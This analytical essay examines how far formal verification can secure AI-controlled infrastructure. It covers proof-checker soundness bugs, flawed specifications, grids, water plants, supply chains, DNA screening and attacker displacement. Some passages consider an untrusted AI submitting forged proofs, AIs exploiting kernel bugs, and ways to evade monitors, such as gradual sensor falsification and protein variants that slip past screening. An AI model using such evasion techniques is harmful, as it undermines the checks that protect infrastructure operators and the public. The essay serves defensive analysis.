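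The replacement's security is also an assumption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that earlier the same week Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, also found by unreleased models. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Valsorda found the result mildly reassuring, because it suggested that the AI companies had examined the new standards and found nothing worse.

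### Bugs in the proof checkers

Someone who accepts a proof from an untrusted AI relies on the program that checks it. Several recent bugs involve Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a flaw in its core checker that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the checker could make it accept any theorem, true or false. Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs still caught the forged proofs.

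Three days later, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, appeared online. Ramana Kumar had built it on another flaw in the core checker. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean accepted it without any suspicious assumptions, as did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Brossard then used the flaw to "prove" that 0 = 1. According to Lean, Nanoda didn't share the flaw, but Kumar had combined it with an unrelated bug in Nanoda, so this time the recommended procedure was vulnerable too.

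Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more of this and says that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (a *kernel* here is the core of a proof checker, not of an operating system).

A milder case followed in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code. Extracting one byte of text from an impossibly distant position gave an empty result in the logic, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The security company's researchers could use that contradiction to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in very few lines. But the forged proof worked only with an extra assumption that the compiler is correct, which Lean lists on request.

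People built these forgeries deliberately, and none of them shows that an honest proof was wrong. But a water company buying software from an AI it doesn't trust has to allow for dishonest proofs. Checking the AI's work with a small program removes the need to trust the AI only if the checker can withstand attack too. Using several independent checkers makes forgery harder, though Kumar got past two.

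This kind of flaw is fairly easy to deal with once someone finds it. Developers correct the checker and run the old proofs through it again.

### Why mistakes end up in the specification

In an experiment from April 2026, the errors found in a verified program were outside the code that had been proved correct. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved its core correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI attacked the code after the proofs were removed. In more than 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the software that runs all Lean programs, and it could crash lean-zip with a 156-byte file that listed an enormous size for its contents. The crash came from the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a specification.

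One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

This theorem guarantees less than it seems to. Two functions that copy their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker will send one made by hand. If somebody notices these gaps, other theorems can fill them.

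A proof checker catches programs that don't meet their specifications, but not wrong specifications. Suppose AI writes 1,000 control programs, of which 100 don't meet their specifications and another 10 meet specifications that are wrong. The checker rejects the 100, so wrong specifications now account for all the remaining faulty programs, up from about 9%. If easier proofs then lead companies to verify ten times as many programs without hiring more people to review specifications, at least 100 programs with wrong specifications and valid proofs will be in use.

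AI can also make bad specifications more dangerous, because it searches for anything the checker will accept. If it is told only to keep the water in the storage tank below 9 metres, it could leave the inlet shut forever. That is easy to spot, but a typing error that gives the valve's closing time as 6 seconds instead of 60 is harder to notice. The AI would correctly derive a threshold of 8.92 metres from that figure and the checker would accept the proof, but the water in the real tank could reach 9.27 metres.

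Contradictory assumptions are worse still. If one line of the model limits the inflow to 0.5 cubic metres a second and another has the pump always delivering 0.6, no real tank fits the model, and every statement about the tank can be proved, including that it never overflows.

When people wrote proofs by hand, the work was slow enough to give them many chances to notice problems. For example, a proof that keeps failing for an odd reason may reveal that the specification is wrong. When an AI finishes a proof overnight, engineers don't see these failures unless they ask it to report them.

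Even a tiny specification can be hard to get right. Programmers have published many proofs of "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the front of text until it reaches a given length. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses a claim that most, if not all, of these proven versions have bugs. A computer may store one accented letter as two characters, so a function can get the stored length right and still produce text that doesn't line up.

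Engineers can test a specification much as they would test a program. For the storage tank, they could check that at least one ordinary day of pumping fits the model, which would expose the contradiction about the inflow. They could then write deliberately bad controllers, such as one that never opens the inlet, and see whether the specification rules them out. Neither check would catch the 6-second valve, because somebody has to time the real valve at the tank to find that error.

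## How much of power, water, logistics and biosecurity can be verified

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want to protect power, water, logistics and biosecurity, but proofs can cover much more of some of these than of others. One engineer with a stopwatch can check the valve on a water tank. A national grid is harder to check because it has an enormous number of parts, many of which belong to other parties. A supply chain runs through companies that may not allow inspections, and nobody knows how to measure whether a new piece of DNA is harmless.

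### Power: proofs for small networks

Some of a grid's safety requirements are easy to write down. On Spain's 400-kilovolt network the upper limit is 435 kilovolts, so the specification for high voltage is

$$V_i(t) \le 435 \text{ kV} \quad \text{for every point } i \text{ and every time } t.$$

The frequency must also stay close to 50 cycles a second, and the grid must settle again after a shock such as the sudden loss of a power station.

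Researchers already try to prove such properties of neural-network controllers. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) lists several that come with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as a system settles. One of them controls voltage in real time. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) is another example, for microgrids, which are small local grids that can run on their own.

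The hard part is showing that the energy-like quantity, $W$, falls in every state the grid might be in, apart from those very close to where it should settle. General-purpose solvers search the whole continuous range of states for a counterexample, which is slow. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) checks a finite mesh of states instead. Suppose that no state $x$ is further than $\delta$ from its nearest mesh point $x_i$, and that the rate of change $\dot W$ varies by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

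$$\dot W(x) \le \dot W(x_i) + L\delta.$$

If $\dot W$ is below $-L\delta$ at every mesh point, it must also be negative at every state in between, so a finite number of checks covers infinitely many states. The method worked on networks that feed electric trains from several substations, even though these networks were too large for the solvers.

The number of mesh points grows exponentially with the number of variables, though. With ten values for each variable, a system with 3 variables has 1,000 mesh points, and one with 20 has $10^{20}$. Checking all $10^{20}$ at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. A national grid has far more than 20 variables, so a proof would have to exploit the grid's structure, for example by treating regions separately.

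Larger networks therefore tend to be tested rather than formally verified. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) used formal verification for small systems and empirical checks for medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for verification rises steeply with size. It calls the guarantee for the medium-sized systems "almost assured", which is reasonable to hope for but has not been proven.

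*Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) trains neural networks to express local conditions that together should make the whole grid stable. The researchers draw random operating states, look for counterexamples, and retrain the networks on any they find. If a million random states contain no counterexample, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three states in a million are counterexamples. That would be very good protection against states that arise by chance, but an attacker would search for any counterexamples that remain.

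ARIA's main example of what its programme might do was balancing an electricity grid. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3, more than twice the annual figure Dalrymple gave on the podcast. ARIA funded SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project on the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to the grid in the next decade. Together, these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. According to the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, AI agents could learn to coordinate them, but grid operators won't adopt such agents without safety guarantees.

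SAGEflex was due to end in May 2026. By then ARIA had dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, though it let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. Ammann's programme is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including one to protect code on millions of Android devices. The change removed one of the likeliest sources of a large demonstration, but it isn't evidence that grids can't be verified, because ARIA's stated reason was the speed of AI progress.

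### How the Spanish grid departed from its models

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected about 55 million people, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's board chair said that none of the investigation's earlier findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

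This accident matters for verification because the grid had passed its safety checks. Digital Substation reports that all the operators' calculations that morning had shown the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning it could lose any single line or power station and keep running.

The trouble came from *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing any useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out what this meant in the last minute and a half. With a typical setting, a plant absorbs 0.203 units of reactive power for each unit of real power. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants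 reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, so they stopped absorbing

$$0.203 \times 500 \approx 100$$

megavars, the unit of reactive power. The voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected plants that had been absorbing another 165 megavars, and the voltage rose further. More plants then disconnected to protect themselves, which took away still more absorption. Half an hour earlier, the operators had reconnected lines and cut exports to stop the grid's power flows from oscillating. That worked, but it also raised the voltage.

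Anybody trying to prove that Spain's voltage would stay within its limit would have needed assumptions like these:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Plants stay connected while the 400 kV grid is below 435 kV | Plants disconnected well before that, and at least ten disconnections broke the rules |
| Conventional plants absorb the reactive power that the operator asks for | Several absorbed less than 75% of it, and Spain had no penalty for this |
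| Operators can connect more reactors (coils that lower the voltage) in time | About 42% of reactor capacity was unconnected, and staff had to switch it by hand |
| Operators know what small solar installations are doing | They couldn't see those under 1 megawatt, many of which disconnected |
| Cutting off some customers in an emergency steadies the grid | It raised the voltage further |

The emergency cut-off is effectively a backup controller. Its designers built it for a power shortage, and it worked as intended, but the problem that day was too much voltage. Bialek notes that blocking the cut-off would not have prevented the blackout either.

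Most of the other failures involved conditions that people could have measured or enforced. Someone working from a list of assumptions would have known to inspect the protection settings, for example, but would have had to do so at a very large number of plants that the grid operator doesn't own.

The list would also have had to keep up with changes to the grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. Software for assessing a grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes, so operators can change the grid faster than the software can check it. EPRI also found that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. The review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in findings that point to how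 the grid was run, but the point about the software doesn't depend on who was to blame.

Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through *inverters*, whose behaviour depends on their software. One such plant caused the first of that day's oscillations. The deeper difficulty, according to Bialek, is that engineers understand single inverters well but not how thousands of them behave together. A company could verify the code in every inverter and still not know whether the grid would oscillate.

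Albustami and Taha designed a check for one of the gaps. The relays that disconnect a plant often measure the voltage inside it, but standard security checks cover the transmission network outside. Their method calculates the voltage at each relay after each event that might happen next. They tried it on four standard test networks and on one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. It flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the seconds in which relays act, and no plant it classed as safe then disconnected. If data about a relay are missing, it reports that no safety conclusion is possible.

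This is the most encouraging result at a realistic size, but it covers one kind of failure, which the researchers knew to include because it had just happened. They confirmed their results with simulations, which are also models. The work did not involve a learned controller.

For Spain, simpler measures would probably have helped more than a proof. Portugal already required its larger wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until the failure spread from Spain. About half of France's shunt reactors can connect automatically. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that solutions to all the problems it found are already technically feasible.

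A verified controller would block an attacker's most direct route, sending the grid harmful commands through its AI. The attacker could still try to change relay settings or inverter software at plants whose correct operation is assumed in the proof. The Granada disconnection removed 355 megawatts, about 1.4% of what Spain was using when the grid failed. A loss of that size would be routine on a stable grid, so an attacker would also need to find the grid in a fragile state or put it in one.

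### Water: a small plant under attack

Much of the research on water uses one plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies real water in six stages at five gallons a minute, or about 27,000 litres a day, which is enough for roughly 180 people using 150 litres each.

The safety requirements for water treatment are mostly limits on quantities such as tank levels, pressures and flows. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) reports that the controllers' programs are simple enough for researchers to have translated them directly into a simulator. The physical process is harder to model because it involves acidity changes and other chemistry as well as water flow.

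*Toward ‘verifying’ a Water Treatment System* (2017) describes an attempt to verify the plant as a whole. The controllers may shut the plant down whenever the sensors show that a limit is at risk, so the researchers switched from asking whether it could become unsafe to asking how often it would shut down. That question matters for attacks as well as accidents, because someone who wants to deprive a town of water doesn't need to break the safety rule if a single false reading will make the plant shut down.

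Most defences tested at SWaT monitor *invariants*, conditions that should hold at every moment if the plant is working normally. For the storage tank with a floor area of $A$ = 100 square metres, the change in level should match the flow meters:

$$\left|\,\Delta h - \frac{(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

If 0.5 cubic metres a second flow in and 0.2 flow out, the level should rise 3 centimetres in ten seconds. Freezing the level gauge defeated the simple monitor, but it would break this invariant at the next reading unless the attacker also falsified a flow meter.

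An attacker can exploit the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by falsifying readings gradually. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 centimetre, the attacker can make each reading rise 1 centimetre less than it should, so after 100 readings, or about 17 minutes, the gauge reads a metre too low. Comparing readings over a longer period would catch this, but small errors in flow meters that have not been tampered with also add up over that period.

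The test results are good but come from few attacks. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports results for two types of detector built on two invariants. The first type classified every reading correctly during the relevant attacks, and the second scored 100% on one invariant and 93.75% on the other. The researchers also ran two attacks on the plant itself and detected both. *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (2019) reports that automated attack software found two attacks that SWaT's established invariant monitors missed.

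The standard set of SWaT attacks is also fairly easy to detect. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes 36 attacks over four days, 26 of which targeted a single point. Only four targeted several points across more than one stage of the plant, as a careful attacker would need to do to keep the readings consistent.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in practice. About 12% of the test data come from periods of attack, according to *SRLR* (2025), but a real plant may go years without an attack. A monitor that checks the plant once a second and misclassifies 1% of normal readings would raise 864 false alarms a day. If each one stopped the plant, the town would get hardly any water.

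Invariants could help to detect attacks like those of 2026, because they can help to show whether a controller is still running the right code (*Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, 2016). If an intruder rewrites the program, as the Iranian-affiliated group did, the water may behave in ways that the original program would not allow. A monitor that checks the invariants would need its own sensors, since that group also falsified the data that operators saw.

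Within the plant, water is probably the easiest of the physical systems to protect with proofs. Instead of falsifying one reading, an attacker would have to falsify several consistently to do more than cause a shutdown. The proofs would not cover poison in the river upstream or a burst main in the town.

### Logistics: cold boxes and other people's decisions

ARIA's SAILS project studies supply chains for medicines. Its leaders run HASH, a start-up that makes software for this kind of work. In 2025 they held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, and turned a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models. ARIA's resulting report, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, proposes six uses for AI with safety guarantees. The project planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026.

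The best candidate is keeping medicines cold. Many of them must stay between 2 and 8°C, and the report cites an estimate that the industry loses more than $35 billion a year when shipments get too warm or too cold. The physics is simple. If the cooling fails, the temperature $T$ inside a box follows roughly

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = k\,(T_{\text{out}} - T)$$

where $k$ depends on the insulation. Take a box at 5°C with $k$ = 0.02 per hour, on a day when it is 30°C outside. It reaches 8°C after

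$$t = \frac{1}{0.02}\,\ln\frac{30 - 5}{30 - 8} \approx 6.4 \text{ hours.}$$

A company could therefore prove that the medicine won't get too warm as long as the box reaches a cold store within six hours, the day is no hotter than 30°C, and the insulation is as good as the maker claims. But it can't prove that the box will get there in six hours. The report notes that time in customs varies widely between countries.

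SAILS proposes several safety rules for this use, some easier to enforce than others. One is that the system must never allow the delivery of a product that has failed its temperature check or still needs one. A simple lock on the release of each batch would enforce this. Another is that the AI must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature failure. This would leave the AI with nothing to recommend if a road closed and every option, including waiting, increased the risk. A third is that the AI must always detect temperature failures correctly, which no proof about software can guarantee if the thermometer is broken.

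The rules are vaguer for bigger decisions. For managing suppliers, the system must not leave quality problems "unaddressed", and someone would have to define that word before a program could check the rule. For decisions about factories over the next five to ten years, the system could only estimate probabilities, according to the report.

Supply chains are less bounded than water plants, mainly because the companies and hospitals in them make decisions. Suppose five drug companies each need 1,000 vials a week, and each has a proof that it can survive the loss of its main supplier. Each proof assumes that the same backup supplier can provide 1,000 vials a week. That supplier can make 2,000, so each assumption is true on its own. But if the main supplier fails all five companies at once, at least three will go short, even though none of the proofs contains an error. The backup supplier may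 also raise its prices or favour an old customer, and hospitals that hear about the shortage may order more than they need.

Companies' records also leave out much of what their staff know about their supply chains. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the project's leaders, Dei Vilkinsons explains that a process that appears to have ten steps may have 50, with 20 branches and several procedures for when things go wrong. The people who run it know these details, but often nobody has written them down. Outside suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share their data.

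To make up for this, SAILS proposes to test AI decisions against large numbers of historical, imagined and computer-generated scenarios, and to certify how likely the decisions are to meet the safety rules. This could be much better than current practice, which relies on spreadsheets and experienced people's judgement. But the certificate would cover a shock like the five companies' shortage only if a person or program had included such a shock in the scenarios.

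Few of the professionals interviewed wanted full automation soon. Many preferred to check and change the AI's decisions before they took effect, and the report makes automated action the last of its six steps to deployment. A verified lock on batches would stop an intruder who controls the AI from releasing spoiled vaccine, but the intruder could still falsify the temperature records or attack a supplier. A rich enough adversary could also buy up the stock, which breaks no specification and may be legal.

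### Biosecurity: known threats and unknown ones

Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers order. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical. "Verification" can mean two different things here.

A company can check whether an order resembles a known threat. If $D$ is a list of dangerous sequences, the specification for an order $s$ might be

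$$\text{if } \operatorname{similarity}(s, d) \ge \tau \text{ for some } d \in D, \text{ then flag } s.$$

Biologists have to choose the list, the measure of similarity and the threshold $\tau$. The proof then concerns only software, like the one for the water tank's remote link. Engineers could also prove that the synthesis machine never starts without the screening program's approval.

Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a living body, which Dickson argues is far out of reach. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus might take years to do its damage. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, responding to a paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark. He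 understands the paper as asking synthesis machines to prove that their DNA is safe for humans, and says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" because scientists don't know what all the DNA in humans does.

The thousand years are a figure of speech, and AI may shorten the wait considerably. But someone would still have to test the model against living things, and some of those experiments would take at least as long as the illness takes to progress.

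Dickson's objection is sound against Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to approve a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful use is verifiably below a cautious limit, because that requires a prediction about biology. It mostly does not apply to the narrower check among Omohundro and Tegmark's examples, synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. One reader's reply, that Dickson attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made, is therefore only half right about DNA.

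In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested the narrower check by using AI to redesign hazardous proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. They produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and worked with four DNA companies to test the screening tools.

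| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools caught | Not all tools detected the variants reliably | On average, 97% of the variants most likely to work |
| What they missed | Thousands of variants | A small fraction |

The "before" entries come partly from the project page for the *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The 97% is an average across the tools and covers only variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep their function. It is a very good result, especially as the companies could install the fix during the study. But an average over test cases isn't an upper limit on the risk from someone who chooses what to order.

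A formal proof would not have prevented the original problem. A tool specified to flag sequences similar to known ones could have met that specification perfectly and still missed a variant that looked different enough. The researchers had to change what the tools look for. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described the next challenge as predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous, which is close to the question that nobody can answer yet.

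Good screening blocks an attacker's easiest option, which is to order a known pathogen's DNA from a company that screens its orders. It does not stop an attacker who has a truly new design or who never orders from such a company.

### The domains ranked

Biosecurity appears twice in this ranking, which runs from the most bounded task to the least:

| Task | Best demonstration | What stays outside the model | What an attacker could still do |
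|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking DNA orders against known threats | Updated tools caught 97% of the likeliest variants on average | Dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on the list | Use a new design, or avoid companies that screen |
| 2. Running a water-treatment plant | Invariant monitors detected both attacks in a live test on a small plant | Contaminated sources, burst mains, some of the chemistry | Falsify several sensors consistently, or trigger a shutdown |
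| 3. Running a power grid | Proofs for small networks, and screening tested by simulation on 2,000 connection points | Wrong settings at plants, small solar installations, interacting inverters | Change equipment that the proof assumes will behave |
| 4. Managing a supply chain | Mathematical models of processes, with pilots planned for 2026 | Prices, customs, rivals' decisions, unwritten knowledge | Attack a supplier, falsify records, or buy up stock |
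| 5. Proving that new DNA is harmless | None | Most of what the sequence might do in a living body | Almost anything, since there is no proof to get around |

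## Whether attackers move to targets left unprotected

When a water company secures its pumps, a gang that would have attacked them may instead attack the next town's pumps or the telephone network. Researchers call this *target substitution*, or displacement. Protecting a few systems with verified AI would make society no safer if every attack moved to a target where it did as much harm, but it would be worth nearly as much as its backers hope if attackers gave up or settled for trivial targets.

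### A model in which the attacker chooses last

In the usual model, a defender with a limited budget protects some targets. The attacker sees what the defender has done and then picks whatever still offers the most. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, write the defender's problem as

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{y \in Y}\ \sum_k (c_k + p_k x_k)\, y_k$$

Here $c_k$ is what the attacker gains by hitting target $k$ when it is unprotected, and $p_k$, which is zero or negative, is how much protection changes that gain. The defender sets $x_k$ to 1 for each target it protects, and the attacker sets $y_k$ to 1 for each target it attacks. $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of plans available to the defender and the attacker. The defender looks for the $x$ for which the attacker's best attack does the least harm.

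Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly. They consider this prudent because an attacker who knows less can't do more harm. The assumption may also be close to true, since their teams of military officers often found in public sources everything they needed to plan a devastating attack.

Suppose a country has four vital systems, and an attacker can attack one of them. The expected harm from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. The country then protects three of the systems, its grid, water and logistics, well enough to cut the expected harm from attacking each by 90%.

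| | Before | After protecting three systems | If the safer grid also helps communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Water | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Logistics | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Communications | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Attacker picks at random (average) | 38.75 | 11.75 | 8 |
| Attacker picks the worst target | 50 | 35 | 20 |

An attacker who picks a target at random now does 70% less harm on average, but one who picks the most harmful target switches from the grid to communications and does only 30% less. Telephone exchanges need electricity, though, so a more reliable grid might also make an attack on communications less harmful. If the figure for communications falls to 20 as a result, the attacker who picks the most harmful target does 60% less harm than before.

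Protecting logistics made no difference against the careful attacker, who would have attacked communications anyway. If the country had protected communications instead, the worst remaining target would have been logistics, at 30.

The order of the work matters less than finishing it. If the country protects the most harmful target first and works down the list, the worst case falls from 50 to 40, 35, 30 and finally 5. The last step reduces it by more than the other three combined. Schneier (2008), a security expert, recommended a paper that similarly concluded that protection makes sense only if it can cover an entire class of targets whose destruction would have very large consequences.

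An attacker may also be able to hit several systems. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) covers attackers who spread a limited budget over many targets. In the example, if the harms add up, an attacker who could hit any two systems would have done 90 units of harm before and could do 40 afterwards, which is 56% less. An attacker who hit all four would do 70% less. The 30% reduction therefore applies to an attacker who picks the most damaging target but can hit only one.

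### Spreading protection more evenly

The protection in the example removes 108 units of expected harm from three systems. If the country could spread the same reduction across all four, leaving each at 11.75, the careful attacker would do 76% less harm instead of 30% less, and the random attacker would do no more harm than when three were protected. Real protection is harder to divide. A government can send its inspectors to different plants each week, but a partial proof about a firewall is of little use.

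*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers this kind of allocation in four settings. In one, the defender can also pay for measures that protect every site at once, such as intelligence or border controls. A measure that cut all four harms in the example by 40% would leave the worst at 30, which is better than protecting three systems by 90% against a careful attacker but worse against a random one.

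Unlike guards and fences, verified components can be copied. Once somebody has proved a firewall correct, a telephone company can install a copy for far less than it would cost to develop and verify a new one. This leaves attackers with fewer unprotected targets, provided that people install the firewall everywhere. A verified controller for the grid is much harder to reuse because its world model describes the grid.

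Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, showed that the defender should still keep the attacker's best available gain as low as possible even when that gain differs from the defender's loss. In a "Blotto" game, each side divides its resources among several battlefields. Another of Powell's 2007 settings has a defender who is unsure which targets the attackers prefer, which is presumably the normal situation.

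### Why attackers don't fill every gap

A grid's operators can respond to an attack by rerouting power, so Brown and colleagues added a third stage:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{x}\ \min_{y}\ c\,y$$

The defender chooses which parts of the system to protect, the attacker chooses which to destroy, and the operators then run what is left as cheaply as they can. In a test on a standard grid with 69 power lines, the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, mostly from unmet demand.

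A natural plan is to protect the four lines that a clever attacker would otherwise cut, and use the other four protections as well as possible. Under this plan, the attacker moved to other lines and caused losses of $538,192 an hour. The best plan reduced the losses to $421,028 an hour, even though it left two of those four lines unprotected. The attacker didn't cut those two because losing them mattered less when the rest of the grid was intact.

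Attackers do move to unprotected targets, but a gap in the defences isn't always worth attacking. Brown and colleagues studied the pipelines of the US oil reserve in Louisiana, where destroying just the two storage sites would stop all the oil. If defenders protected a backbone of critical parts, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other parts to bring output below half. Systems with a few such bottlenecks are the most promising places for expensive protection, including proofs.

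The full three-stage problem was too hard to solve for real grids in 2006. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) formulated it for a transport network.

Attackers can avoid protected targets only if they know which ones they are. In Brown and colleagues' model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, extra patrols and sensors that a smuggler could see raised the chance of detection from 4% to at most 11%. A hidden set of sensors and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%, although smugglers would eventually find out about them. A water company using verified software could also hide its defences, because it can let anyone check the proof without announcing which pumps are protected.

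### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from terrorism in the 1970s. In January 1973, airports in the US and elsewhere introduced metal detectors. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that hijackings fell steeply and other hostage-takings rose greatly over the next three years. The switch made sense because a kidnapping can also bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and a lot of publicity.

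Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent attacks of every kind, and adds a term for the new policy. In simplified form,

$$a_{i,t} = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_\ell \beta_{ij\ell}\, a_{j,t-\ell} + \gamma_i D_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

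where $a_{i,t}$ is the number of attacks of kind $i$ in quarter $t$, and $D_t$ switches from 0 to 1 when the policy begins. The coefficients $\beta$ show how the different kinds of attack move together, $\gamma_i$ is the immediate effect of the policy on attacks of kind $i$, $\mu_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is whatever the rest doesn't explain.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage attacks and assassinations. They also reduced incidents involving diplomats, so some of the benefit spread to places without a metal detector. When the US fortified its embassies, fewer attackers tried to seize the buildings, but assassinations increased in the long run as attackers turned to US diplomats outside the embassy grounds. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, found that the embassy programme also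 put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

The size of the effect is less certain. University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found one-for-one substitution after the metal detectors. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security:

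| Type of attack | Change per unit of time |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | About 6 fewer |
| Other attacks | About 6.8 more |
| All attacks together | No statistically significant change |

These figures look like almost complete displacement, but four of the five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than five. It is also hard to know how many kidnappings would have happened anyway in the 1970s. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the total stayed the same.

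Counting attacks can miss a change in their severity. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that kidnappings in the 1970s had more casualties than hijackings. NSF, the US science funding agency, reports that Sandler reached a similar conclusion about attackers who bypassed buildings and targeted people instead. There may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people. In the four-system example, this would be like driving an attacker away from water, at 40, and towards an unlisted system, at 60.

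Some attackers also got past the metal detectors by smuggling plastic guns onto planes, and at the start of the 1980s many hijackers threatened to light bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. Attackers may therefore respond to a new defence by getting around it as well as by switching targets, and the two responses can be difficult to tell apart. A gang that finds the pump's remote link protected might move on to another town, or it might stay and attack the gauge.

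### When attacks don't move

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) gives a more hopeful picture. It covers 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with especially complete information on 828 of them, and estimates how each new security measure affected the time until the next attempt. Metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But the measures studied significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings, such as those for ransom or a flight to Cuba.

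This makes it harder to believe the usual story that the measures pushed terrorists from hijacking to kidnapping, because few would have needed to switch if the measures barely affected terrorist hijackings. However, the data may contain too few terrorist hijackings to show an effect. The people the measures did stop had fewer alternatives, since kidnapping doesn't help someone who wants to fly to Cuba.

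Earlier work also suggests that a successful defence prevents later attacks. Landes estimated in 1978 that without passenger screening and the higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings, mainly in the US, than the 11 that took place between 1973 and 1976. Holden found in 1986 that each successful US hijacking for ransom led on average to two more attempts, whereas failed ones led to none. The attacker–defender model does not account for this imitation. Ransomware could follow a similar pattern, since a utility that pays may attract another gang.

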